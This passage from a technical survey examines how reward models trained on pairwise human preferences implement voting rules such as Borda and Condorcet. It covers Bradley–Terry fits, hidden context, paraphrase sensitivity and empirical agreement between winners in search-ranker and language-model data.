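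Exact copies are easy to find and merge. Near-copies are harder to handle, and Halpern and colleagues point out that they arise naturally when the candidates are sampled from a language model. For a given prompt, the model often assigns most of its probability to a few substantive answers, and each answer can appear in many forms that differ only in wording, order or length. The number of variants of each answer in the pool depends on the sampling and filtering, not on annotators' preferences.

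In the 51/49 example, the number of versions of C in the pool can decide the Borda winner. Suppose a developer draws 64 responses, each a version of A, B or C. If one is a version of C, C makes up 1.6% of the pool and A has a higher Borda score than B. If two are versions of C, C makes up 3.1% and B has the higher score.

The guarantee for the von Neumann winner covers only exact clones, as Halpern and colleagues also note. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.505, so the von Neumann winner puts all its weight on A. Now add a paraphrase A′ that loses to B and beats A, each with probability 0.505. The three form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a weight of one third. B's weight has risen from zero, even though A′'s win probabilities are all within 0.01 of A's. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) claims that adding "variants or copies" of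 one AI agent does not distort the probabilities of unrelated agents, which is true of copies but too strong for variants.

The example depends on a near tie between A and B. For a fixed matrix with a unique von Neumann winner, the combined weight of an option and its paraphrase approaches the option's original weight as the paraphrase gets closer to an exact clone, though the split between the two can still jump. The combined weight converges because any limit of the winners is itself a winner of the pool with an exact clone, where the combined weight must equal the original.

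Procaccia and colleagues, whose results Halpern and colleagues survey, propose a way to make reward models less sensitive to near-copies among the responses. They place the responses in a geometric space and weight each one by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response, so responses in crowded regions get small weights. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of the two responses' weights. If similar responses have similar win probabilities, adding a near-copy barely changes any response's score.

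In the 51/49 example, the weights of all versions of C would add up to C's share of the space, however many there were. B would still come first if that share exceeded 2%. With this repair, the result depends on how the designers measure distance between texts instead of on the number of paraphrases.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit does to other preferences

A developer can fit Bradley–Terry scores $s_i$ to any set of comparisons, including comparisons that no scores can reproduce. Write $\sigma$ for the logistic function, so that the model's probability of $i$ beating $j$ is $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of labels for the pair $i, j$, and assume there are enough that the observed win rates equal the true ones. The fit maximises the log-likelihood

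$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\big[\,p_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j) + p_{ji}\log\sigma(s_j-s_i)\,\big].$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives one equation for each option:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i-s_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The right side is the number of comparisons that option $i$ won, and the left side is the number the fitted model predicts it would win. The fit therefore matches each option's total wins, but it need not match the result of any particular pair.

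Now suppose every pair has the same number of labels. Dividing by that number turns the right side into $(K-1)B_i$, where $B_i$ is the Borda score. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to both sides for the comparison of $i$ with itself gives

$$G(s_i) = (K-1)B_i + \tfrac12, \qquad\text{where}\quad G(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma(t - s_j).$$

The function $G$ is the same for every option, and it is strictly increasing because $\sigma$ is. So $s_i > s_j$ exactly when $B_i > B_j$, and the option with the highest fitted score is the Borda winner.

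For the 51/49 example, the equations give scores of 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| A beats C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B beats C | 1 | 0.82 |

Both rows for A add up to 1.02, as they must, but the fit predicts that B beats A two times in three, when B actually loses narrowly. More data would not correct this, because the calculation already assumes exact win rates. The error comes from fitting a single scale to a matrix that violates strong stochastic transitivity.

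Sometimes no finite scores maximise the likelihood, for example when one option always wins and the likelihood keeps increasing with its score. To prevent this, developers can add a small penalty on large scores, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$, which adds a multiple of $s_i$ to the left side of each equation. The left side is still the same increasing function of the option's score for every option, so the scores keep the Borda order.

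The argument also works if the developer draws both responses of each pair independently from a distribution $q$, because $n_{ij}$ is then proportional to $q_i q_j$. The equations set $\sum_j q_j\,\sigma(s_i - s_j)$ equal to $\sum_j q_j\,p_{ij}$, and the scores rank responses by their average win probability against an opponent drawn from $q$. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem in this form. They trace the equation for the totals to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and the result on the order of the scores to Anderson and colleagues in 2009, who had it in nearly the same form.

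### Which pairs have labels

In practice, annotators compare only some of the pairs, and they label some pairs more often than others. In the 51/49 example, the scores depend on which pairs annotators compare. They are shown here with A's score set to 0.

| Pairs with labels | Score of B | Score of C | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally | 0.71 | −0.80 | B |
| A–B and A–C | −0.04 | −0.04 | A |
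| A–B and B–C | −0.04 | No lower limit | A |
| A–C and B–C | No upper limit | −0.04 | B |

With only two pairs, the fit can reproduce both probabilities exactly. If the labels cover A–B and A–C, the likelihood equations give $s_A - s_B = s_A - s_C = \ln(0.51/0.49) \approx 0.04$, so A comes first. Leaving out B–C removes the comparisons that gave B its advantage. In the last two rows, the score gap between B and C grows without bound, because B always beats C and no finite gap gives a probability of 1.

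The fit depends on how the labels are divided among the pairs, even when every pair has some. If A–C and B–C have equal numbers of labels and A–B has $n$ times as many, the fit ties A and B at $n = 24.5$ and puts A first for any larger $n$. Adding copies to a pool is equivalent to labelling some pairs more often. A pool with $m$ copies each of A and B and one C has $m^2$ A–B pairs but only $m$ A–C pairs and $m$ B–C pairs, so A takes the lead when $m$ exceeds 24.5.

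When preferences form a cycle, the developer's choice of which pairs to compare can put any option first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes a population of three groups in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the data leave out C–A comparisons, the fitted scores rank A above B above C. Leaving out A–B puts B first, and leaving out B–C puts C first. If the groups are the same size and each pair has the same number of labels, all three scores are equal.

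Even when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST), unbalanced labels can make a fitted reward model rank another option above the Condorcet winner. In the four-option matrix that satisfied SST but had no underlying scores, option 1 beats every other option. Suppose annotators compare only 1 with 3, 3 with 4, and 2 with 4, and the first option in each pair wins with probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. With option 4's score fixed at 0, the fitted scores are $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ for option 3, $0.41 + \ln 4 = 1.79$ for option 1, and $\ln 9 = 2.20$ for option 2. The model ranks option 2 first, although that option loses to option 1 in 70% of comparisons.

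If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the fit recovers the true scores from any set of pairs that links all the options, given enough labels. If the preferences satisfy only SST, the fit still ranks the Condorcet winner first when the labels are spread equally over the pairs, or when the two options in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is because the row condition gives the Condorcet winner the highest average win probability under any weighting of the opponents.

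### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the Borda result into research on reinforcement learning from human feedback. It studies what it calls hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context when developers pool the labels of many people, as they usually do. Other examples are momentary errors of judgment, facts that only the annotator can see, and the criterion the annotator had in mind.

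In their model, an annotator with hidden context $z$ assigns utility $u(a, z)$ to response $a$ and picks the response with the higher utility, or either with probability 1/2 if they are equal. The preference matrix is the average of these choices over the distribution of $z$. Their theorem states that the fitted utilities then rank the responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate free score for every response, and a penalty on the squares of the scores. Real training violates the first three assumptions to some degree, and the winner can change if pairs are not drawn uniformly or if responses do not have separate free scores.

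The motivating example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the customers who give feedback come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who needed to know about it.

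Suppose 80% of students gain 0.1 from the other content and 20% gain 1 from the information about the grant. The average gain is 0.08 for the other content and 0.2 for the grant information. If annotators reported their utilities and the developer fitted a regression to them, the fit would converge to these averages, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. Comparisons record only that 80% prefer the other content, so the reward model gives it the higher score. This result isn't specific to Borda, because with two options the other content is also the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winner.

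Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators who know how the data will be used may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the 51/49 example, B wins even though the 51% who rank the options A, B, C prefer A. They could lower B's score by claiming to prefer C to B, but A wins only if nearly all of them do this. When 48% of the population does, B's score drops to 0.505 and A wins with 0.51.

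Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues study an Anthropic dataset in which some raters compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both parts gets no input showing which criterion produced a label, so the two criteria act like two groups of voters, with sizes set by the amount of data collected for each.

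Siththaranjan and colleagues address this with a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of one number. On this dataset, the distributions were wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests) exploit that conflict. When the researchers penalised responses with uncertain scores, the model preferred jailbroken responses much less often. The distributions show where annotators or criteria disagree, but someone still has to decide how to settle the disagreement.

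Later work has generally accepted the Borda result, with qualifications about the assumption of free scores and the way annotators label the pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting rules, treats the result as an example of a training objective that implements a particular voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral.

### Reward models that cannot score every response freely

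A real reward model is a neural network with shared parameters, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. Researchers have mostly studied a simplified version, in which each response is a point in a fixed space and its score is a linear function of its coordinates. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) proves that such a model can violate unanimity by scoring response B above response A when every annotator prefers A to B. This can happen even if every annotator judges every pair.

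None of the four winners has this flaw. If everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers $i$ to $j$, then $i$ beats $j$ and does at least as well as $j$ against every other option, so $j$ cannot be the Condorcet or Borda winner. $j$ also cannot be a Copeland winner, because $i$ beats $j$ and every option that $j$ beats. A von Neumann winner gives $j$ no weight, because moving that weight to $i$ would produce a lottery that beats the original one.

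The flaw comes from the model's limited capacity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with one annotator and three responses at the points $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-\delta, \delta)$, for small $\delta$. The annotator values a response at half its first coordinate plus its second, so the ranking is $a$, $c$, $b$. (They allow any fraction in place of one half.) The fitted score is also a weighted sum of the two coordinates, but its weights must form a vector of length 1.

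Since $a$ is far from both other responses, the likelihood depends mostly on placing $a$ well above them, and the best weights are almost exactly $(1, 0)$. The comparison of $c$ with $b$ barely affects the likelihood because the two points nearly coincide. With these weights, $c$ scores about $-\delta$ and $b$ scores 0, so the model ranks $b$ above $c$. If only $b$ and $c$ are available later, the reward model picks $b$, even though the only annotator preferred $c$.

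Disagreement can have a similar effect to an artificial limit on the length of the weights. If annotators disagree about a pair, the likelihood penalises a large score gap in either direction. When the disputed pairs point in enough different directions, these penalties limit the weights without an explicit rule.

More flexible models can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Their proof for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, so a more flexible model needs a larger pool to fail. They also show that choosing the comparison data can help. Under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity when the compared responses are all the same distance apart and the directions between them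 are uniformly distributed. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent majority order. These proofs show that failures are possible, but they don't indicate how often large reward models fail.

### From scores to a distribution of responses

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the language model they started with, so training does not simply return the response with the highest score. In the idealised solution, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that the responses with the highest Borda scores then grow in probability by the largest factor, though this may not make them the most likely.

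If the original model produces A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, training on the fitted scores from the 51/49 example with $\beta = 1$ raises A to 64% and B to 22%. B overtakes A only when $\beta$ exceeds 2.5. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty, the trained model produces the Borda winner every time. The paper regards this as a defect, which the von Neumann winner shares. With two options and a 50.1% majority, both methods produce the majority's choice every time and switch completely if the majority does.

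Borda differs from the other rules even with the penalty. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that Borda with such a penalty still fails important requirements from voting theory, while the penalty improves the properties of the von Neumann winner.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that a language model should aim at a distribution in any case. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, they think the model should produce it 60% of the time. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitted scores achieve this, because probabilities proportional to $e^{s}$ reproduce every pairwise ratio. Otherwise the scores can miss the target. For people with fixed rankings, Xiao and colleagues take that target to be each option's share of first places. In the 51/49 example, the shares are 51% for A, 49% for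 B and nothing for C. The fitted scores give 29%, 58% and 13%, so the language model would produce C, which nobody ranks first, about one time in eight. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can always recover these shares, because two populations with different first choices can have the same preference matrix.

### When the fit selects the Condorcet winner

Xiao and colleagues also ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well if its reward model can miss a Condorcet winner. They answer that in practice only one annotator usually judges each pair, since a second would double the cost. They prove that if every pair in the pool has exactly one label, the fitted scores put the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and reproduce the whole majority order if the pairwise results form one.

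With one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so an option's average win rate is its number of victories divided by $K-1$. The Borda and Copeland orders are therefore the same, and a Condorcet winner comes first. A Condorcet winner that wins all its labels has no finite best score, so the fit needs the small penalty described earlier. If the labels form a cycle of three, the scores are equal.

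The Condorcet winner in this theorem is the winner of the collected labels, which may not be the option that the population prefers. Suppose three people drawn at random from the 51/49 population judge one pair each. A beats both B and C with probability $0.51^2 \approx 0.26$. B beats A with probability 0.49 and always beats C, so B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.49. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle. The reward model therefore picks B almost twice as often as A, even though it always picks the Condorcet winner of its labels when there is one.

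More generally, suppose a share $x$ of people rank A, B, C and the rest rank B, C, A. With one randomly drawn annotator per pair, A comes first with probability $x^2$ and B with probability $1-x$. A is the likelier result only if $x$ exceeds 0.618, so a 60% majority is not enough. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use such a population to criticise the Borda rule. Three of five people prefer blue to red and red to green, and the other two prefer red to green and green to blue. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has 7 Borda points against blue's 6. With one random annotator per pair, red would still come first more often than blue, 40% of the time against 36%.

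The result is better if the same person judges every pair for a prompt, because a consistent labeler's favourite response is the winner by all four definitions. In the 51/49 example, that favourite is A 51% of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's procedure for an early instruction-following model, in which a labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons.

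A reward model also combines labels across prompts. Suppose it treats a thousand similar prompts as one, and each pair of similar responses has one label per prompt. The model then has in effect a thousand labels per pair, so the win rates are fractions instead of zeros and ones, and the scores go back to the Borda order. The theorem treats one prompt at a time, so how far real reward models pool labels in this way remains an empirical question. The theorem is therefore a weaker explanation of practical success than Xiao and colleagues suggest.

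Developers have a more dependable method when each pair has several labels. Before fitting, they replace each pair's labels with a single label for the majority's choice. Every win rate becomes 0 or 1 again, so the scores follow the Copeland order. The population's Condorcet winner then comes first if each majority label matches the population's majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI developers already reduce their labels to majority votes because they regard the disagreement as noise. Xiao and colleagues call the usual agreement with the Condorcet winner "largely incidental" because it results from the cost of labels, and they recommend majority labels if developers start to collect more than one label per pair.

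| Labels for each pair | Order of the fitted scores | First in the 51/49 example |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate labels, the same number for every pair | Borda | B |
| One label for the majority of a very large sample | Copeland | A |
| One label, from a different random annotator for each pair | Copeland on those labels | A 26%, B 49%, three-way tie 25% |
| One label, from one annotator who ranks all the options | That annotator's ranking | A 51%, B 49% |

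Majority labels treat a 51% majority the same as a 99% one, so a small sampling error can reverse a label. In the 51/49 example, 100 annotators per pair are too few to make A's two narrow majorities reliable, while a model fitted to the individual labels would almost always rank B first. Majority labels also make the fitted model sensitive to copies, as the Copeland winner is. If the best responses in a pool form a cycle, adding a paraphrase of one of them can give the highest score to the response that beats it.

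## How often the winners agree in measured data

Every disagreement so far comes from a matrix built to produce it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated training on their five-person population, in which blue is the Condorcet winner and red the Borda winner. With probability close to 1, reinforcement learning from human feedback chose red and a training method based on maximal lotteries chose blue. Because they chose the population themselves, the experiment can't show how often such conflicts occur. Estimating that requires matrices measured for some other purpose, and the most detailed figures come from search engines and from sampled responses of language models.

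### Search rankers

A ranker is a function that orders documents by their relevance to a search query. Zoghi and colleagues took 136 rankers from MSLR, a Microsoft dataset in which experts labelled documents for relevance to given queries. Each ranker uses a single document feature, such as PageRank.

Each comparison of two rankers merged their ranked lists into one and simulated a user who clicked on some of the results, with click probabilities that depended on the expert labels. The clicks determined which ranker the user was taken to prefer. Each of the 9,180 pairs was compared 400,000 times, for about 3.7 billion comparisons in all. This keeps the standard error of each win probability below 0.001, so estimation error can reverse a majority only when two rankers are almost tied.

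From this one matrix they drew smaller problems. For each pool size from 1 to 136, they picked 10,000 random sets of rankers and checked for a Condorcet winner. The share of pools that had one fell rapidly as the pools grew. They also computed the other winners and counted how often each two definitions overlapped:

| Definitions compared | Share of matrices in which they overlapped |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
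| Borda and random walk | 94.81% |
| Von Neumann and random walk | 82.11% |
| Von Neumann and Borda | 77.66% |
| Copeland and random walk | 56.15% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The random walk winner is a fifth definition, related to PageRank. A walker moves from option to option and is more likely to move to options that often beat the current one. The winner is the option the walker visits most in the long run. Like the Borda winner, the random walk winner depends on the size of each victory and can differ from the Condorcet winner.

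Overlap is a lenient measure because, for the von Neumann winner, Zoghi and colleagues counted an overlap whenever the other definition's winner was in the support, however small its weight. In the cycle of three with weights of 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73, every option is a Copeland winner and is in the support, so all three definitions overlap. Yet the lottery draws the Borda winner only 18% of the time. Under a stricter criterion, that the support contain every Copeland winner, the two definitions agreed in 94.2% of matrices.

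In at least 26% of all matrices (77.66% minus 51.49%), the Borda winner was in the von Neumann support but was not a Copeland winner. None of these pools had a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is always the only Copeland winner and the only member of the support, so the Borda winner would have matched both definitions or neither.

In 22% of matrices, the Borda winner was outside the von Neumann winner's support. The von Neumann lottery beats the Borda winner in these matrices, at least when the von Neumann winner is unique. Some of them may have had a Condorcet winner that beats the Borda winner, as in the 51/49 example, and others may have had a cycle at the top. The published percentages don't separate these two cases.

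Borda and von Neumann still agree far more often than chance would predict. Half of the sampled pools have more than 68 rankers, and a random pick from 68 rankers would land in a support of three only about 4% of the time.

Dudík and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same rankers and counted the options each von Neumann winner used (its support). Among more than a million matrices, no winner used more than five options. The great majority used one or three, and fewer than 0.03% used five (a unique winner always uses an odd number). With independent random margins, the winner of a 68-option pool would typically use about 34. Search rankers are therefore much closer to a total order than random matrices are, with only small cycles at the top.

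Small supports help explain the 99.94%. When the support is a single option, that option is the Condorcet winner, so it is also the Copeland winner. When the support is a cycle of three, a Copeland winner outside it needs many wins elsewhere to make up for its losses to the cycle, as option 4 had in the five-option matrix. Dudík and colleagues also found that options in the support tended to lose to few others. They conclude that the Copeland winner is roughly a more restrictive version of the von Neumann winner.

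It is unclear how far these figures apply to other data, because all million sampled pools come from one matrix. Two random pools of 100 rankers have about 74 in common, so the same few strong rankers repeatedly decide the result.

The users are also simulated, and the results depend on the click model. The main experiment uses an "informational" model, which imitates someone who wants to learn about several sides of a topic and keeps reading after finding a good document. Two other standard models are a "perfect" user, who examines every document, and a "navigational" user. Zoghi and colleagues report that with either of these, the full set of 136 rankers has a Condorcet winner, which is therefore also the Copeland and von Neumann winner. With informational clicks, the set has no Condorcet winner. They suspect that informational users see more of the list than navigational users and so produce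 more intransitive results. That can't be the whole explanation, since the perfect user sees the entire list and there is still a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues consider the informational model more realistic than the perfect one, but neither paper tests the models against real clicks.

Finally, a pool of single-feature rankers probably contains many that barely help to find relevant documents, and the Borda winner may be whichever ranker beats those by the most. Responses sampled from one language model are likely to be closer in quality, which would weaken this effect.

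### Sixty-four responses to a prompt

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) study how to choose among a language model's responses without retraining the model. For each prompt, they sample 64 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. A second model, trained on preference data, reads two responses at a time and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Completing the preference matrix for a prompt takes 2,016 estimates, one for each pair of responses.

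They compare two selection rules on this matrix. Best-of-Nash solves the margin game by linear programming to find the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over the 64 responses, and draws one response from it. Borda selection, which they call Borda Best-of-N, averages each response's win probabilities against the other 63 and returns the response with the highest average. Because both rules use the same matrix, any difference in the results comes from the rules.

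The two rules gave very similar results, so Hosseini and colleagues checked how often they choose the same response. In 73.8% of sub-samples of 64 responses, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner. In those cases, the same response is also the Copeland and von Neumann winner, and Best-of-Nash always returns it. They don't say which dataset the figure comes from.

All four definitions agreed in nearly three quarters of the response pools, but in at most about half of the search ranker pools. They can agree only if the Copeland and Borda winners overlap, which happened in 51.49% of the sampled ranker pools.

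Hosseini and colleagues call the other 26.2% "non-Condorcet sub-samples", but these may include two kinds of sub-sample. Some may have no Condorcet winner, in which case Best-of-Nash draws from at least three responses, barring ties, and might draw the Borda winner. Others may have a Condorcet winner that differs from the Borda winner, as in the 51/49 example. Best-of-Nash then always returns the Condorcet winner, while Borda selection returns a response that loses to it. The paper doesn't report how many sub-samples are of each kind, so 73.8% is only a lower limit on how often a Condorcet winner exists.

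With 64 options, the margins alone guarantee agreement only if the Condorcet winner beats every rival more than 98% of the time. Since the winners agree so often, the matrices must have some regularity close to strong transitivity. Hosseini and colleagues describe the agreement as "a structural property of the data", but it may be due as much to the model that filled in the matrix. A trained network tends to respond to the same qualities in every pair, much like a single consistent judge, whose matrix would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Annotators with conflicting tastes could produce more cycles. The model is trained to predict their average preferences, but how well it reproduces the cycles is unknown.

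An error in the model could also push the figure the other way. As Hosseini and colleagues write the algorithm, the preference model reads each pair in only one order. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the score of whichever response it reads first, and responses 1, 2 and 3 should score 0, 0.06 and 0.12. If it always reads the lower-numbered response first, response 1 beats 2 and response 2 beats 3, because the bonus is larger than the gap of 0.06. But response 3 beats 1, because the gap of 0.12 is larger than the bonus. The three form a cycle even though response 3 is the best. Measuring each pair in both orders and averaging would remove the cycle.

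### Win rates under the two rules

To measure the quality of the chosen responses, Hosseini and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (following instructions). Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each chosen response with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged every pair in both orders, and the response won only if both judgments favoured it. Split judgments counted as draws, worth half a win each.

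| Dataset | One random response | Borda selection | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Best-of-Nash outperforms Borda selection by 1.0, 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points. Borda selection achieves 91%, 96% and 88% of Best-of-Nash's gain over a random response, so most of the improvement comes from choosing among 64 responses, whichever of the two rules is used.

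The paper reports no standard errors, but a rough calculation is possible. If the two rules choose from the same pools, they can differ only on the prompts where the Borda winner is not the Condorcet winner. Suppose this is 26.2% of prompts on every dataset. Let $d$ be the difference between the two rules' scores on such a prompt, which lies between −1 and 1. If the true gap is small, the standard error of the average difference over 100 prompts is about

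$$\sqrt{\frac{0.262 \times E[d^2]}{100}} .$$

If the judge's verdicts on the two responses are independent, $E[d^2]$ is about 0.5 for evenly matched responses without draws, and about 0.29 if 43% of verdicts are draws, as they were for Best-of-Nash in another of the paper's experiments. The standard error is then between 2.7 and 3.6 points. Verdicts on two responses to the same prompt are probably correlated, because the judge compares both with the same reference answer. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error to between 1.9 and 2.6 points. The largest gap, 3.1 points, is only about 1.6 times the smallest of these standard errors.

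The errors could be smaller than this. If each of the 100 prompts had a single verdict, every rate in the table would be a multiple of half a point. Most are not, so the figures probably average several runs. Repeated runs reduce the error from sampling responses but not the error from having only 100 prompts. The gap on UltraFeedback may therefore be real. The other two gaps are too small to count as evidence for either rule. All three have the same sign, but this would happen by chance one time in four if the rules were equally good.

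Nash Mirror Descent approximates the same von Neumann winner as Best-of-Nash, but by repeated small updates instead of linear programming, so their results should match. They differ by 0.4, 1.0 and 2.1 points, not much less than the gaps between Best-of-Nash and Borda selection. On HelpSteer2, Nash Mirror Descent is 0.1 points behind Borda selection.

Averaging over all prompts also makes any real difference between the rules look much smaller, because the rules agree on most prompts. If they agree on 73.8% of prompts, an overall gap of 3.1 points means a gap of about 12 points on the rest, and an overall gap of 1 point means about 4. Detecting an overall gap of 1 point at two standard errors would take roughly 3,000 to 5,000 prompts, assuming independent verdicts as above. Computing both winners first and sending the judge only the prompts on which they differ would take fewer verdicts.

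The win rate also doesn't test what the von Neumann winner guarantees. The guarantee covers only opponents from the pool of 64, under the preference model's probabilities. The reference answer is outside the pool, and the win rate uses a different model's judgments. Best-of-Nash could beat every other response in the pool and still do no better than Borda selection against the reference.

Hosseini and colleagues also compared Best-of-Nash with an ordinary reward model. They fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter language model twice on HelpSteer2 comparisons, once to give each response a Bradley–Terry score and once to judge pairs directly. With 128 responses per prompt, the highest-scoring response beat the human-preferred response 64.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for Best-of-Nash and 47.0% for a random response. Best-of-Nash changed both the preference model and the selection rule,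 so the 4-point gap may arise because the pairwise model is a better judge. On the same dataset, with the judge held fixed, Best-of-Nash led Borda selection by only 0.9 points. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that how the developer models preferences matters more than which winner the system computes. With 100 prompts, however, the 4-point gap is within sampling error.

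### Leaderboards and elections

Leaderboards that rank whole AI models have real human votes, but papers about them usually report a single ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* is a partial exception. Its maximal lottery for LMArena puts all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that lottery is the only von Neumann winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats every other model in the pooled votes, so it is also the Condorcet and Copeland winner. The main results do not include Borda scores, so they don't show whether all four definitions pick the same model.

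The inference is weaker because the paper sets the margin to 0 when two models have never been compared, as if they had tied. Missing data therefore helps a model avoid defeat. A model without any votes would tie with every rival, and putting all the weight on it would satisfy the von Neumann condition.

The pooled result also hides large differences between groups of voters. The paper groups LMArena's votes by the language of the prompt and calculates how often two randomly chosen groups disagree about which of two models is better. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the rate is between 42% and 47%. For example, Opus 4 Thinking is stronger overall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash does much better among non-English groups. These are the most extreme pairs, so they are little guide to the rate for a typical pair. Still, the definitions could all give the same winner for the pooled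 votes but different winners within the groups.

The closest large sample of rankings by people comes from online polls. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new voting rule, examines 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked-choice votes, and finds a Condorcet winner in 73.62% of them. This is almost the same as the 73.8% for language model responses, but it measures something weaker, because a poll with a Condorcet winner may have a different Borda winner.

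The same paper also covers council elections from 2012, 2017 and 2022, which average 719 voters per candidate, and all of them have a Condorcet winner. The number of voters may explain part of the contrast with online polls. Many of those polls presumably have few participants, and ten voters drawn at random from an evenly divided population tie about a quarter of the time. A single tie at the top is enough to leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. If the same holds for comparisons of model outputs, part of the disagreement measured with a few labels per pair would disappear with more labels.

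## Which disagreements matter when choosing among model outputs

A system that samples several responses and returns one has to pick a winner even when the definitions disagree. No pick then satisfies every definition, and two numbers measure the tradeoff. The average win rate is the pick's chance of beating an option drawn at random from the pool. The worst win rate is its chance of beating the option it does worst against. The table gives both for the 51/49 example, the cycle of three and the six-option matrix.

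| Example | Pick | Chosen by | Average win rate | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | A | Condorcet, Copeland, von Neumann | 51% | 51% |
| 51/49 | B | Borda | 74.5% | 49% |
| Cycle of three | Option 1 | Borda | 61.7% | 45% |
| Cycle of three | 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73 on options 1, 2 and 3 | Von Neumann | 50% | 50% |
| Six options | Option 4 | Copeland | 53.7% | 25% |
| Six options | Option 6 | Borda | 57% | 48% |
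| Six options | 1/3 each on options 1, 2 and 3 | Von Neumann | 50.8% | 50% |

In the 51/49 rows, the average covers the other two options. In the other rows, it covers the whole pool and counts an option's comparison with itself as 1/2, because a lottery may draw the same option it is being compared with. If the 51/49 rows used that convention, A and B would average 50.7% and 66.3%.

Picking B instead of A loses 2 points in the worst case and gains 23.5 on average. In the six-option matrix, the Copeland winner, option 4, does badly. It trails option 6 in both columns, and its only advantage is winning 52% of their direct comparisons.

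A response's average win rate is the better guide if it will compete with ordinary output, such as another sample from the same model. Its worst win rate matters more if a rival can see the response and choose its answer accordingly. The worst win rate is also less sensitive to the contents of the pool, since extra copies of weak options change the average but not the minimum.

### Can the labels detect the difference?

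Suppose a developer wants to know whether A really beats B. The test is one-sided, with a 5% risk of finding a majority where there is none, and should have an 80% chance of detecting a true win probability $p$. It needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

labels. The first term in the numerator sets the threshold that the observed win rate has to pass, and the second allows for sampling error around the true value.

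| True win probability | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 15,450 |
| 0.52 | 3,860 |
| 0.55 | 620 |
| 0.6 | 150 |
| 2/3 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 15 |

Telling 0.51 from 0.50 therefore takes about 15,000 comparisons. With the earlier figure of 10,000 labels, 0.51 is two standard errors above 0.5, but a test would still miss the majority more than a third of the time. A also has to beat C, and an 80% chance of detecting both majorities takes about 21,000 comparisons on each pair. Showing that B has the higher Borda score, with the same error rates, takes only about 50 comparisons for each of A and B against randomly drawn opponents.

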